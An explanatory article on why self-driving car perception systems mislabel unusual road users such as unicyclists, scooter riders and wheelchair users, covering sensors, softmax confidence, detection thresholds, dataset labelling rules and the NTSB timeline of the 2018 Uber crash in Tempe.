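# How self-driving cars misperceive unusual road users and objects

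## How a self-driving car detects, labels and tracks what is around it

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car for some or all of a journey. It uses measurements that cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) take many times a second. The software's perception system turns these measurements into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, speed and label. Other parts of the software use the list to estimate where the objects will move and to choose a path among them. The labels come from a short list of classes, such as vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, which the software has learned to recognise from examples. The software is most likely to make errors with things that rarely or never appeared in those examples, such as a person on a unicycle or a couch in the lane.

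The harm an error does depends partly on who is responsible for the driving. Under driver assistance, the software controls steering and speed while a human in the driver's seat watches the road and has to correct it. In driverless operation, nobody in the vehicle has that duty, and the driver's seat may be empty. Test cars often fall between the two. The developer wants the software to drive unaided, but a paid operator supervises it, as in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Driverless operation is now routine in some places. Waymo (2026), which runs robotaxis in American cities, counted nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026.

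Developers limit such a system to its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they designed it for. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, reports in *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) that it had to validate its system in dust storms before it could open a driverless route from Fort Worth to El Paso. An operator can keep its vehicles out of snow by excluding snow from the domain, but it cannot control who walks or rides on a public street.

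### One cyclist, from the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a car is driving along a city street at 13 metres per second, about 47 km/h. It is 40 metres from a junction. A cyclist is approaching the junction from the right at 5 metres per second and is 15 metres from the car's lane. If neither slows down, they will reach the same spot in about three seconds.

The camera is the most useful sensor for identifying an object because it records colour and texture, including details such as wheels and a rider's posture. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates the ability to classify objects as very high for cameras, moderate for lidar and low for radar. A single image does not show how far away an object is, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. According to *SARFusion* (2026), a paper on combining cameras with lidar, this ambiguity is a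 particular problem for distant, partly hidden or weakly textured objects. Darkness and direct sunlight also degrade the image, as the review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes, and so do raindrops, grime and ice on the lens on an ordinary car.

Lidar sends out laser light and measures what comes back. Each return gives one point in space, and together the points form a point cloud that shows the cyclist's position and rough shape by day or night. Waymo (2021) said its lidar could reach up to 300 metres, and Aurora now claims more than 450 for its own. But the points become sparse with distance and carry little information about appearance. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) judged that lidar data was too poor for even humans to recognise some small objects, such as strollers. Heavy rain and fog degrade the data further.

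Radar is less affected by bad weather. It measures distance from the delay of a radio echo and speed from the shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect), so a single reading shows motion. But the shift captures only motion towards or away from the sensor. The cyclist here is mostly crossing the car's line of sight, so the radar would register about 1.8 of the rider's 5 metres per second. Radar also has coarse resolution, and an echo that bounces off a second surface can produce a radar ghost, a detection where no object stands.

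Sensor fusion combines the three. It merges an image region that looks like a rider with a cluster of lidar points in the same direction, producing one object with a label and a distance. Fusion can also expose errors. Waymo explained in 2021 that if a camera picks up a stop sign, lidar can show that it is a reflection in a shop window. Peri and colleagues used a simple version of fusion, keeping a lidar detection only if a camera-based detector had reported something close by. This removed many false reports of rare objects, but it also discards any object that only the lidar picks up.

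Detection and classification usually happen together. A neural network, called the detector, draws a box around each object and calculates a score for every class on its list. It is trained on recorded scenes in which people have drawn the boxes and named the classes. The objects and scenes in those recordings, and how often each appears, make up its training distribution.

A single box doesn't show where the cyclist is going, so the system tracks the object by matching its boxes from one reading to the next. If the box moves half a metre between readings and there are ten readings a second, the speed is 5 metres per second. The tracking history also lets the system keep an object on its list while it is hidden, as when a truck blocks the view of a car that has just overtaken it. Aurora goes back to the raw data at this stage. A network repeatedly takes a small crop of lidar, radar and camera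 readings around each object and corrects its position, velocity and orientation.

The system predicts an object's path from its history and its label. If a cyclist is 15 metres from the car's lane and moving towards it at 5 metres per second, the system should predict arrival in three seconds. If it has labelled the cyclist a pedestrian and relies on a typical walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, it will predict arrival in ten seconds, well after the car has passed. A few more readings ought to correct this, so a wrong label probably does most harm when an object has only just appeared or when its history is unreliable. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the developer Argo AI and the League of American Bicyclists recommended a distinct class for cyclists because they behave differently from pedestrians and scooter users.

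Finally, the planner, the software that chooses the car's own path, makes the car brake or steer. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 28 metres to stop. It has 40 metres, which leaves 12 metres, or 0.9 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes engage.

Current systems are less strictly sequential than this. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and passes on a list of objects along with "embeddings", long strings of numbers that carry information without named classes. A second model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images of rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, which a separate layer checks. *ML at Waymo* (2026), a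 set of slides by Tsui, Waymo's head of machine-learning platforms, shows the same arrangement. In this design a wrong label does not necessarily lead to a wrong path, because the decoder also receives other information. Neither document reports how much weight the label has.

### Why an unfamiliar object gets a familiar label

According to *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), most deployed detectors use a fixed set of classes and have no explicit way to handle anything else. The class lists in public research datasets are short. Waymo labels vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs in the lidar part of its public perception dataset. Its companion dataset on path prediction uses vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and "other", according to py123d's software documentation, *Waymo Open Dataset*. In *nuScenes* (2020), another widely used driving dataset, annotators marked wheelchairs and strollers, but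 the detection benchmark leaves both out and merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one pedestrian class. Commercial systems may well use longer lists. Aurora, for example, names vehicles, motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists "and more".

A detector with such a list can do two things with a unicyclist. If the score for some class exceeds the detection threshold, the minimum for a report, the detector assigns the unicyclist that class. If no score exceeds it, the detector discards the box and reports nothing. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined both outcomes on everyday photographs. Detectors located unknown objects more easily when they resembled a known class, but also mistook them for that class more often. A unicyclist has a wheel, pedals and an upright human body, so a detector seems more likely to give it a wrong or approximate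 label than to report nothing.

The score that comes with the label is a poor guide to whether the object is familiar. Many classifiers calculate it with a function named softmax. The network first produces a raw score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides by the total:

confidence in a class = *e*^(raw score of that class) ÷ sum of *e*^(raw score) over all classes

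Suppose an ordinary cyclist gets raw scores of 2 for vehicle, 5 for pedestrian and 9 for cyclist, the only three classes. Raising e to each score gives about 7, 148 and 8,103. These add up to 8,259 (before rounding), so the confidence in "cyclist" is 8,103 ÷ 8,259, or 98.1%. Now suppose a unicyclist matches every class far less well, and each raw score is 8 points lower.

| Class | Cyclist: raw score | Cyclist: confidence | Unicyclist: raw score | Unicyclist: confidence |
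|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2 | 0.1% | −6 | 0.1% |
| Pedestrian | 5 | 1.8% | −3 | 1.8% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 98.1% | 1 | 98.1% |

The confidence is identical, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that the score measures which known class fits best, and that because the shares must sum to one, some class receives a large share even if none fits. An appendix to *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings against reading the score as certainty that go back to 2016.

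Some detectors use a sigmoid function instead of softmax, as Peri and colleagues did. It converts each class's raw score into a number between 0 and 100% without regard to the other scores. In the example, the unicyclist's score for "cyclist" would fall from 99.99% to 73%. This helps only if the raw scores drop for unfamiliar objects, which training on known classes does not guarantee.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give a mathematical reason to doubt a classifier's confidence on inputs very unlike its training data. They studied classifiers built from ReLUs, a very common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. Far from the training data, the raw scores of such a network change along straight lines, so the gaps between them generally keep widening and the confidence in the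 leading class almost always becomes high.

Their result concerns inputs far from anything in the training data, but a unicyclist closely resembles a known class. Chen and colleagues tested unknown objects that resemble known ones, using photographs of aircraft. Among aircraft of unknown types to which the classifier had given a confidence of at least 90%, an ordinary confidence threshold accepted 48% as known types with an older image network, and 87% with a stronger one that also recognised the known types better. The experiment did not involve traffic, but it suggests that better recognition of known classes does not necessarily solve the problem. Researchers have proposed other scores for detecting unknown objects.

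### Five failures that look alike from outside

Self-driving errors arise at different stages, which accounts of them often fail to distinguish. In a missed detection, the perception system does not report a cyclist at a junction. In a misclassification, it reports an object in the right place but gives it the wrong class. In a false detection, it reports an object where there is none, or none that matters. Aurora (2021) gives the example of a system that labels a cloud of exhaust an obstacle, which makes the vehicle stop suddenly. In a wrong path prediction, the position, speed and label are all correct, but the system expects the cyclist to stop at the junction and the cyclist rides on. Finally, the vehicle can respond wrongly to an object it has perceived correctly, for example when the planner has an accurate forecast of the cyclist's path but still brakes too late.

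A video of the car braking late for the cyclist fits at least three of these failures, and only the system's internal records can show which one occurred. The repair depends on which it was, because more labelled pictures of cyclists may fix a misclassification but won't fix a planner that brakes too late.

Benchmark scores also blur the categories of error, because they usually count one class at a time. Aurora illustrates labelling errors with a scene of five parked cars and a dumpster, in which the system reports six cars. In the score for cars, the dumpster counts as a false detection, even though the system has detected a real object and only misclassified it. If the benchmark also included a "dumpster" class, the same error would count a second time, as a missed dumpster.

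Peri and colleagues argue that a detector should get partial credit in such cases, since mistaking a child for an adult is safer than missing the child. The argument is convincing for those two classes, which move in similar ways, but weaker where the wrong class implies different motion. If the system labels a rider as street furniture, for example, it still tracks the rider as an object but predicts that they will stay still.

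### What the detection threshold trades away

The developer's choice of threshold determines how the detector's errors are split between misses and false detections. In a hypothetical test with five real cyclists, the detector makes eight reports of cyclists, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The first, second, fourth and sixth reports are right, and the detector does not report the remaining cyclist at any score. Precision is the share of reports that are right, and recall is the share of real cyclists that the detector finds.

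| Threshold | Reports kept | Cyclists found | False detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.35 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.35 doubles the number of cyclists found, because it lets in real riders with weak scores, perhaps those who are distant or half hidden. It also lets in anything else with a weak score, and each false detection in the car's path could make the car brake. At ten readings a second, even one false detection in every 10,000 readings comes to between three and four an hour.

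Tracking filters out many false detections, since the planner can wait to see whether an object persists. But three more readings take 0.3 seconds, during which the car from the example travels nearly four metres. A maker of driver-assistance systems has some room to accept more missed objects in return for fewer false stops, provided the driver is watching the road, but a driverless car has no driver to notice what the system misses.

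Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as a single number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. In this example, it is the mean of the precision values at the points where each real cyclist joins the list, with zero for the one never found: (100 + 100 + 75 + 67 + 0) ÷ 5, or 68%. Mean average precision is the mean of the AP values for all classes. The rule for counting an object as "found" is a convention. On nuScenes, Peri and colleagues accepted a report if its centre lay within a set distance of the real object's centre, using limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

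Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but a car in traffic runs at one threshold, so two detectors with the same AP can cause false braking at very different rates. Researchers usually choose the threshold that gives the highest mean average precision on the known classes, according to Montoya and colleagues. Objects outside those classes do not affect the choice.

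### The long tail

A few kinds of object appear very often in driving data, while many others appear rarely. Mostipak, in *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, counted 493,322 annotations of cars in nuScenes, 1,072 of strollers and 49 of ambulances. The *data card nuScenes* lists 503 wheelchairs and 208,240 adult pedestrians. The long tail is the set of objects and scenes that are individually rare but that vehicles collectively encounter all the time. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they encounter even a once-in-a-million-miles object every week.

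Road users and objects can be rare in different ways. Some belong to a rare class, a kind of object that seldom appears. Mostipak reports that annotators found donkeys in only 9 of 344,966 frames of SearchAD, a collection of rare objects from eleven driving datasets. Others are rare examples of a common class. SearchAD has a separate category for pedestrians with walking sticks, but a detector with a single pedestrian class groups them with all other pedestrians, so it can have a high AP for pedestrians and still detect those with walking sticks poorly. Common objects can also occur in rare arrangements, such as a cyclist who carries a ladder.

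Mostipak works for Voxel51, a company that sells tools for searching such data, and so has an interest in concluding that searching the data is more useful than collecting more. But the arithmetic is sound. A fleet that records twice as much ordinary driving will record about twice as many strollers, but also about twice as many cars, so strollers will be just as rare in the data. Adding more classes also doesn't solve the problem of rare arrangements of objects. If a cyclist is carrying a ladder, the detector may label both correctly while the planner leaves room only for the width of the bicycle.

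## Unicycles, high-wheel bicycles and wheelchairs

Waymo's 2021 blog post *Beyond the bike lane* shows some of the more unusual cycles that the company's cars had encountered on public roads. They include a tandem, a recumbent (ridden leaning back, with the pedals in front), a velomobile (a recumbent inside a streamlined shell), a unicycle and an "octo-bike", presumably a cycle for eight. The list has no high-wheel bicycle, or penny-farthing, the Victorian design with a huge front wheel and the rider above it.

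The post is Waymo's own account of its product and contains no detection data. Waymo did not report how its software classified the unicyclist, how far away the rider was when detected, or what the car did next. A photograph of a unicycle shows that a camera recorded one, but the software may still have labelled the rider a pedestrian.

Waymo also said that it prepares for cyclists unlike any it has encountered by staging rare scenes on closed courses and then varying them in simulation. One simulated cyclist covers 100 metres in two seconds, or 180 km/h. Waymo also uses simulation to judge real events. In Phoenix, a cyclist fell from the sidewalk into the road in front of a test car, and the human specialist at the wheel stopped the car. Waymo simulated the scene without the intervention and concluded that the software would have responded safely. That conclusion depends on the accuracy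 of Waymo's simulator, which outsiders cannot check from the post.

### Which class an unusual rider gets

How a detector handles a unicyclist depends partly on the instructions that annotators followed when labeling its training data. Three widely used research datasets, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and Argoverse 2, label unusual riders differently.

The nuScenes dataset has separate categories for wheelchairs and "personal mobility", which seems the natural place for a scooter rider. Its benchmarks exclude both, so finding either does not raise a detector's score. The dataset has no category specifically for unicycles.

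*Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025), a paper on making AI models follow long labelling instructions, reprints the rules Waymo's annotators used for pedestrians. Annotators label people on kick scooters, Segways, skateboards "etc." as pedestrians, and draw a single box around the rider and the device. They label a person riding a bicycle as a cyclist. The pedestrian rules mention neither unicycles nor wheelchairs. A unicyclist could count as a pedestrian under the "etc." or as a cyclist under a broad reading of "bicycle".

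Another of these rules, which could matter more for odd-looking riders, tells annotators to leave an object unlabelled if they cannot tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. Training normally treats anything unlabelled as background, so a detector may learn to ignore the riders that annotators could not identify. The paper adds that Waymo's labels often break the company's own rules, so even a clear rule does not guarantee consistent examples. Waymo also publishes a longer list of classes that includes tree trunks and curbs but has no class for scooter riders or wheelchair users.

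Argoverse 2 has 30 classes and comes closest to covering such riders. Its official documentation, *Sensor Dataset*, defines a bicycle as a non-motorised, pedal-driven vehicle that "typically has two wheels", which could include a unicycle. The first version of the dataset, *Argoverse* (2019), required two wheels and so excluded unicycles and tricycles. An annotator who decides that a unicycle is not a bicycle can use Argoverse 2's "wheeled device" class, which covers anything that transports a person and fits no more specific class, with examples from skateboards to golf carts. The person on it is then a "wheeled rider". An electric unicycle is a "wheeled device" either way, because it has a motor and no pedals.

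Argoverse 2 has a separate class for wheelchairs, but it covers only the chair. The dataset defines a pedestrian as a person, possibly seated, who is not riding in or on a vehicle, and a wheeled rider as a person carried by a wheeled device. A wheelchair user could fit either definition, depending on whether the annotator considers the chair a vehicle.

| Road user | nuScenes | Waymo Open Dataset | Argoverse 2 |
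|---|---|---|---|
| Unicyclist | No category of that name | Pedestrian rules silent; pedestrian or cyclist | Bicyclist or wheeled rider |
| Kick-scooter rider | Probably "personal mobility", outside the benchmark | Pedestrian | Wheeled rider, on a wheeled device |
| Wheelchair user | "Wheelchair", outside the benchmark | Pedestrian rules silent; probably pedestrian | Chair has a class; the person's class is unclear |

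Other classifications differ further in how they group wheelchair and scooter users. *InfraParis* (2023), a French driving dataset, labels wheelchair users as "riders", along with cyclists, skateboarders, people on horses and the drivers of road-cleaning cars. The European standards body ETSI also groups wheelchair and scooter users with cyclists, under the entry *P2 Bicyclist* in its vocabulary for vehicles. Some newer datasets put scooters in a separate class. *Mixed Signals* (2025) has one for electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways, and *PALIN* (2026) has one for people riding scooters, including kick scooters.

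However, a detector needs enough examples to learn a new class. *MicroVision* (2026) uses street scenes recorded from a bicycle and an electric scooter, and labels people riding scooters separately from cyclists and pedestrians. It leaves out mopeds and large cargo cycles because they appeared too rarely and would have unbalanced the data. This is reasonable for training a detector on five classes, but the detector does not learn how to label a cargo cycle.

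These rules also determine what counts as an error. On Waymo's public data, a detector that labels a scooter rider a pedestrian is counted as correct, so its score doesn't measure whether it can tell riding from walking. Yet *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company's own account of its test programme, calls it important for the system to differentiate scooter riders from people on foot. The software in Waymo's cars therefore probably distinguishes the two, even though the public labels do not. This makes the published rules only weak evidence of what a robotaxi does, although they are good evidence of what research detectors learn.

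### One wheel, a high head and a standing rider

From the side, a bicycle appears as two wheels about a metre apart, with a frame between them and a rider leaning forward. A unicycle appears as one wheel under an upright body, which is closer to the outline of a pedestrian. From directly ahead, the two look more alike because an ordinary bicycle also appears to have only one narrow wheel. A detector might therefore label the same unicyclist a cyclist from the front and a pedestrian from the side, though this is an inference from the shapes, not a test result.

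Earlier detectors struggled even with ordinary bicycles. In *The Self-Driving Car's Bicycle Problem* (2017), Fairley reported that Deep3DBox, a leading camera-based method at the time, found 89% of the cars in a standard benchmark but only 74% of the bicycles. It estimated the direction of more than 88% of the cars but only 59% of the bicycles. Nuno Vasconcelos, a vision researcher, told Fairley that bicycles have less bulk than cars, vary more in shape and colour, and often have things hung on them. Detectors have improved greatly since then, and cars with lidar do not depend on images alone. But a unicycle's direction of travel is probably still harder to detect than a bicycle's, because a unicycle has no separate front and rear wheels to show which way it points.

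Height can mislead a camera in a different way. An object's height in the image shrinks in proportion to its distance, so a system that assumes a typical height for a person can work out how far away the person is. If the assumption is wrong, so is the distance:

estimated distance = true distance × assumed height ÷ real height

Suppose a camera system estimates distance by assuming that a person's head is 1.75 metres above the road. At 20 metres, a penny-farthing rider whose head is 2.4 metres above the road would seem to be 14.6 metres away, and a wheelchair user whose head is at 1.3 metres would seem to be 26.9 metres away. These heights are illustrative, but anyone above the assumed height would seem closer than they are, which makes the car more cautious. Anyone below it would seem further away, which leaves the car less room to stop than it calculates. Lidar removes most of this error,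 and a camera system can reduce it by using the point where the wheels touch the road.

A low outline can also make a person harder to detect. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of camera systems for protecting people outside cars, lists the low visual profile of wheelchairs as a cause of missed detections and adds that systems may confuse wheelchairs with small vehicles or static obstacles. Mistaking a wheelchair for a static obstacle would be the more serious error for path prediction, since a system would not predict that a static obstacle will cross the road. The review describes these as typical difficulties but gives no error rates.

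Riders of scooters and electric unicycles combine the outline of a pedestrian with the speed of a cyclist. Waymo's 2022 account of its tests describes scooter and skateboard riders the same way and adds that they change direction suddenly. Waymo's cars encountered these riders eight to nine times as often in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where Waymo had developed its core set of test scenarios. Riders who passed within 3 metres at more than 5 metres per second were 17 times as frequent. Road users that a developer's cars rarely meet in a suburb can therefore become a daily occurrence when the developer moves to a city centre.

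Posture itself may make detection harder. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight detectors, five designed for pedestrians and three for general use, on street images in which each person's pose was known. For each feature of the pose, it compared detection rates between groups, such as people with their legs apart and people with their legs together. The detectors did worse on people with parallel legs, with straight elbows, or seen from the side. They also missed more people when something hid the lower body than when it hid the upper body or head.

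Someone who stands on a scooter and crosses in front of a car often has parallel legs and is seen from the side. The study tested detectors only on pedestrians, so its result suggests but doesn't show that scooter riders would be harder to detect. Of the detectors tested, Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest people overall and had the smallest bias on every feature of pose.

### A unicyclist predicted at walking speed

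Suppose a unicyclist rides at 5 metres per second, the detector labels them a pedestrian, and the path predictor assumes a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. After three seconds, the rider has travelled 15 metres and the predicted rider 4.2 metres. The difference is

(5 − 1.4) metres per second × 3 seconds = 10.8 metres,

or about three lane widths. These figures are illustrative. A predictor that uses the rider's measured speed avoids most of the error. If the tracking history gives 4.5 metres per second instead of 5, the prediction is only 1.5 metres out after three seconds, whatever the label.

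Overestimating a road user's speed can be more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose a system groups wheelchair users with cyclists, as InfraParis and ETSI do, and predicts that a person crossing at 1.4 metres per second will move at 5. It predicts that they will cross a 3.5-metre lane in 0.7 seconds, but they need 2.5. For the remaining 1.8 seconds, the system predicts a clear lane while the person is still in it. Here too, a measured speed would correct most of the error.

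The label still matters because a rider's measured speed does not show what they will do next. The Waymo test programme includes a scooter rider who starts along a crosswalk like a pedestrian and then suddenly leaves it, into the path of the car. A predictor with the correct speed could still predict that the rider will continue to the opposite kerb. Waymo's core scenarios from Chandler covered scooters that travelled along the road like vehicles or over crosswalks like pedestrians, but did not adequately cover riders who switched between the two or rode against the traffic.

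Average prediction errors can hide how well a system predicts the movements of such riders. An appendix to *Argoverse 2* (2023) reports tests of a simple predictor that finds similar movements in its training data and copies what happened next. It made six guesses for each road user, and the error was the distance from the closest guess to where the road user ended up. This error averaged 1.31 metres for pedestrians, 2.80 for cyclists and 5.87 for vehicles.

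The paper explains that errors are smaller for pedestrians because they move more slowly, and warns that a small error for a pedestrian can matter more than a large one for a vehicle. The test included 677 pedestrians and 87 cyclists. If a dataset labels scooter riders as pedestrians, a few large errors for those riders will hardly change the pedestrian average.

In guidelines summarised by The Robot Report, Argo AI and the League of American Bicyclists recommended that a car slow down and leave more space when its prediction of a cyclist's movements is uncertain. They also asked developers to train on recumbents and electric bicycles, and to use prediction models specific to cyclists. Slowing down does not depend on correct classification, so it would help even with a penny-farthing missing from the training data, provided the system detects that uncertainty. As the softmax example showed,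 an unfamiliar object can still receive a high confidence score.

### The cyclist who balanced at a stop sign

In 2015, a Google self-driving test car apparently detected a cyclist correctly but could not determine how to respond. *A Cyclist’s Encounter with an Indecisive Google Self-Driving Car* (Crowe, 2015) retells the story of Gregg Tatum, who rode up to a four-way stop in Austin, Texas, at almost the same moment as the car. The car was slightly ahead and had the right of way. Tatum did a track stand, stopping and balancing with both feet on the pedals.

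The car waited several seconds and then inched forward. Tatum rocked his handlebars to keep his balance, and the car stopped abruptly. By his account, this happened three times, and the car was still less than halfway through the intersection. It finally drove on. Two people inside were laughing and apparently typing, and Tatum thought they were trying to teach the car about the situation. He said he felt safer with the car than with a human driver.

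The story is one cyclist's anecdote, first posted on a cycling forum, with no record from the car. If it is accurate, the car probably did detect the bicycle, since it responded to small movements. The software more likely took each movement as a sign that Tatum was setting off, and so predicted his path wrongly. A human driver would understand that a cyclist balancing on the spot was waiting.

The planner may also have contributed. Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked with Google's team, told Crowe that the developers had programmed special behaviour for four-way stops early in the project. They made the car a little more assertive because it would wait too long at a busy junction if it never advanced while someone else was present. The car's creeping forward and then stopping is consistent with a design that asserts its right of way but yields whenever the other party moves. Templeton's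 remarks explain the design but do not establish that it caused the car's behaviour in Austin.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Unlike anecdotes, controlled studies can measure how often detectors miss a group of road users, at least when that group appears often enough in the data. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets for differences in miss rate by age, gender and skin tone. The miss rate for children was 20.14% higher than for adults. The difference by age was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so the result does not depend on a single detector or dataset.

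Size is an obvious possible cause. A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, so the researchers compared the box sizes of detected and missed pedestrians, and of adults and children. If size is the main cause, a sharper camera would help more than additional training pictures of children. A seated wheelchair user is also shorter than a standing adult and may share part of the disadvantage. The study did not test this because it did not separate people by mobility aid.

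The evidence on skin tone conflicts. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) found that several detectors performed uniformly worse on pedestrians with darker skin. Its training data contained roughly 3.5 times as many examples of people with lighter skin, which may have been one reason. The 2023 study found similar average miss rates for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people, and for women and men. The two studies used different detectors and images, so the later result doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong, but it does weaken the general claim that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often. The finding on children is much more consistent.

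These tests all ran research detectors on camera images. A robotaxi that also has lidar and tracks a child over many readings may miss far fewer children.

The shortage of examples makes such a comparison difficult for wheelchair users. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which annotated more than 90,000 people in driving datasets, found that children, wheelchair users and people on personal mobility devices were extremely underrepresented. For nuScenes, the *data card nuScenes* lists only 503 boxes for wheelchairs and 395 for personal mobility. These counts overstate the variety, because annotators drew boxes twice a second in 20-second clips, so one person who stays in view can account for about 40 boxes. The 503 wheelchair boxes could therefore represent as few as 13 people.

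*X World* (2021), a paper on accessibility and autonomous driving, described people with disabilities as entirely absent from large datasets. This was an overstatement, since nuScenes includes boxes for wheelchair users, but the paper's argument about combinations of road users and situations holds. A safety test needs wheelchair users in the most dangerous situations, such as crossing a junction at night. If a tenth of the wheelchair boxes in nuScenes came from night scenes, there would be about 50 of them, possibly from only one or two people, which is too few for a meaningful detection rate.

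Staged recordings can supply some of the missing examples. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset from Polytechnique Montréal, contains footage of people with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, sorted into nine categories. Five of these involve wheelchairs and distinguish a person alone in a wheelchair from someone pushing an occupied or empty one. A path predictor could use these distinctions, because the person pushing an occupied chair controls where it goes. But all the recordings come from a single day and show the same few devices, so a detector that does well on them may have learned to recognise those three wheelchairs rather than wheelchairs in general.

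## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian recorded as killed in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and published a detailed timeline. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the main account of the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software.

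The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was on a test route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. The software had been in control for 19 minutes while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). Herzberg was crossing from the central median where there was no crosswalk. The car's system reported no sensor faults.

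### The last six seconds

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The table shows how the software labelled her from then on and where it predicted she would go. "Other" was Uber's label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
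| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
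| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car began to slow slightly about 1.5 seconds before the impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

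The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, though some press coverage suggests otherwise. KQED wrote that the car did not "immediately" identify her as one, which suggests that it did so later. WLRN (2019) reported that the system could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle. The later timeline also corrected two details in accounts from 2018. The NTSB's preliminary report that May listed the labels in the order unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, and said that the system recognised the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. Fortune (2018) repeated both details.

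It is less clear why the labels were wrong. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, so until then the software probably had little data on her beyond her shape from lidar. A person pushing a bicycle also combines the outlines of two classes. Streetsblog (2020) blamed software that was not programmed to recognise a person walking with a bicycle. This is plausible, but the NTSB did not make that finding and mentioned only that identifying objects is difficult for any such system.

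The software must have been able to recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, because the NTSB explains what it did with those it had recognised there. The crosswalk affected a separate step, predicting a pedestrian's path. But the NTSB also wrote, confusingly, that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* took this to mean that the software could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks.

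### Why the software did not predict that she would cross

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and its "goal", which was where objects of that class typically go from that position. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

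Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and treated the object as new. For example, 4.2 seconds before impact, it changed Herzberg's label from "other" to "vehicle". Although it had already been detecting her for more than a second, it predicted that she would stay where she was. Once the "vehicle" label had lasted 0.3 seconds, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car, but then the label changed again.

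Her earlier positions contained enough information for a much better prediction. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the median. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left lane, which the road's dimensions put about 6 metres from the median. She had therefore walked about 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or roughly 1.75 metres per second. The left lane was 4.15 metres wide, and the car was in the next lane. At a steady pace, she would reach the car's lane after

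4.15 metres ÷ 1.75 metres per second = 2.4 seconds,

which is 1.5 seconds before impact. That is when the software did in fact place her partly in the car's lane. The positions are approximate, but even a predictor that simply extended her movement in a straight line could have forecast the conflict almost four seconds before impact.

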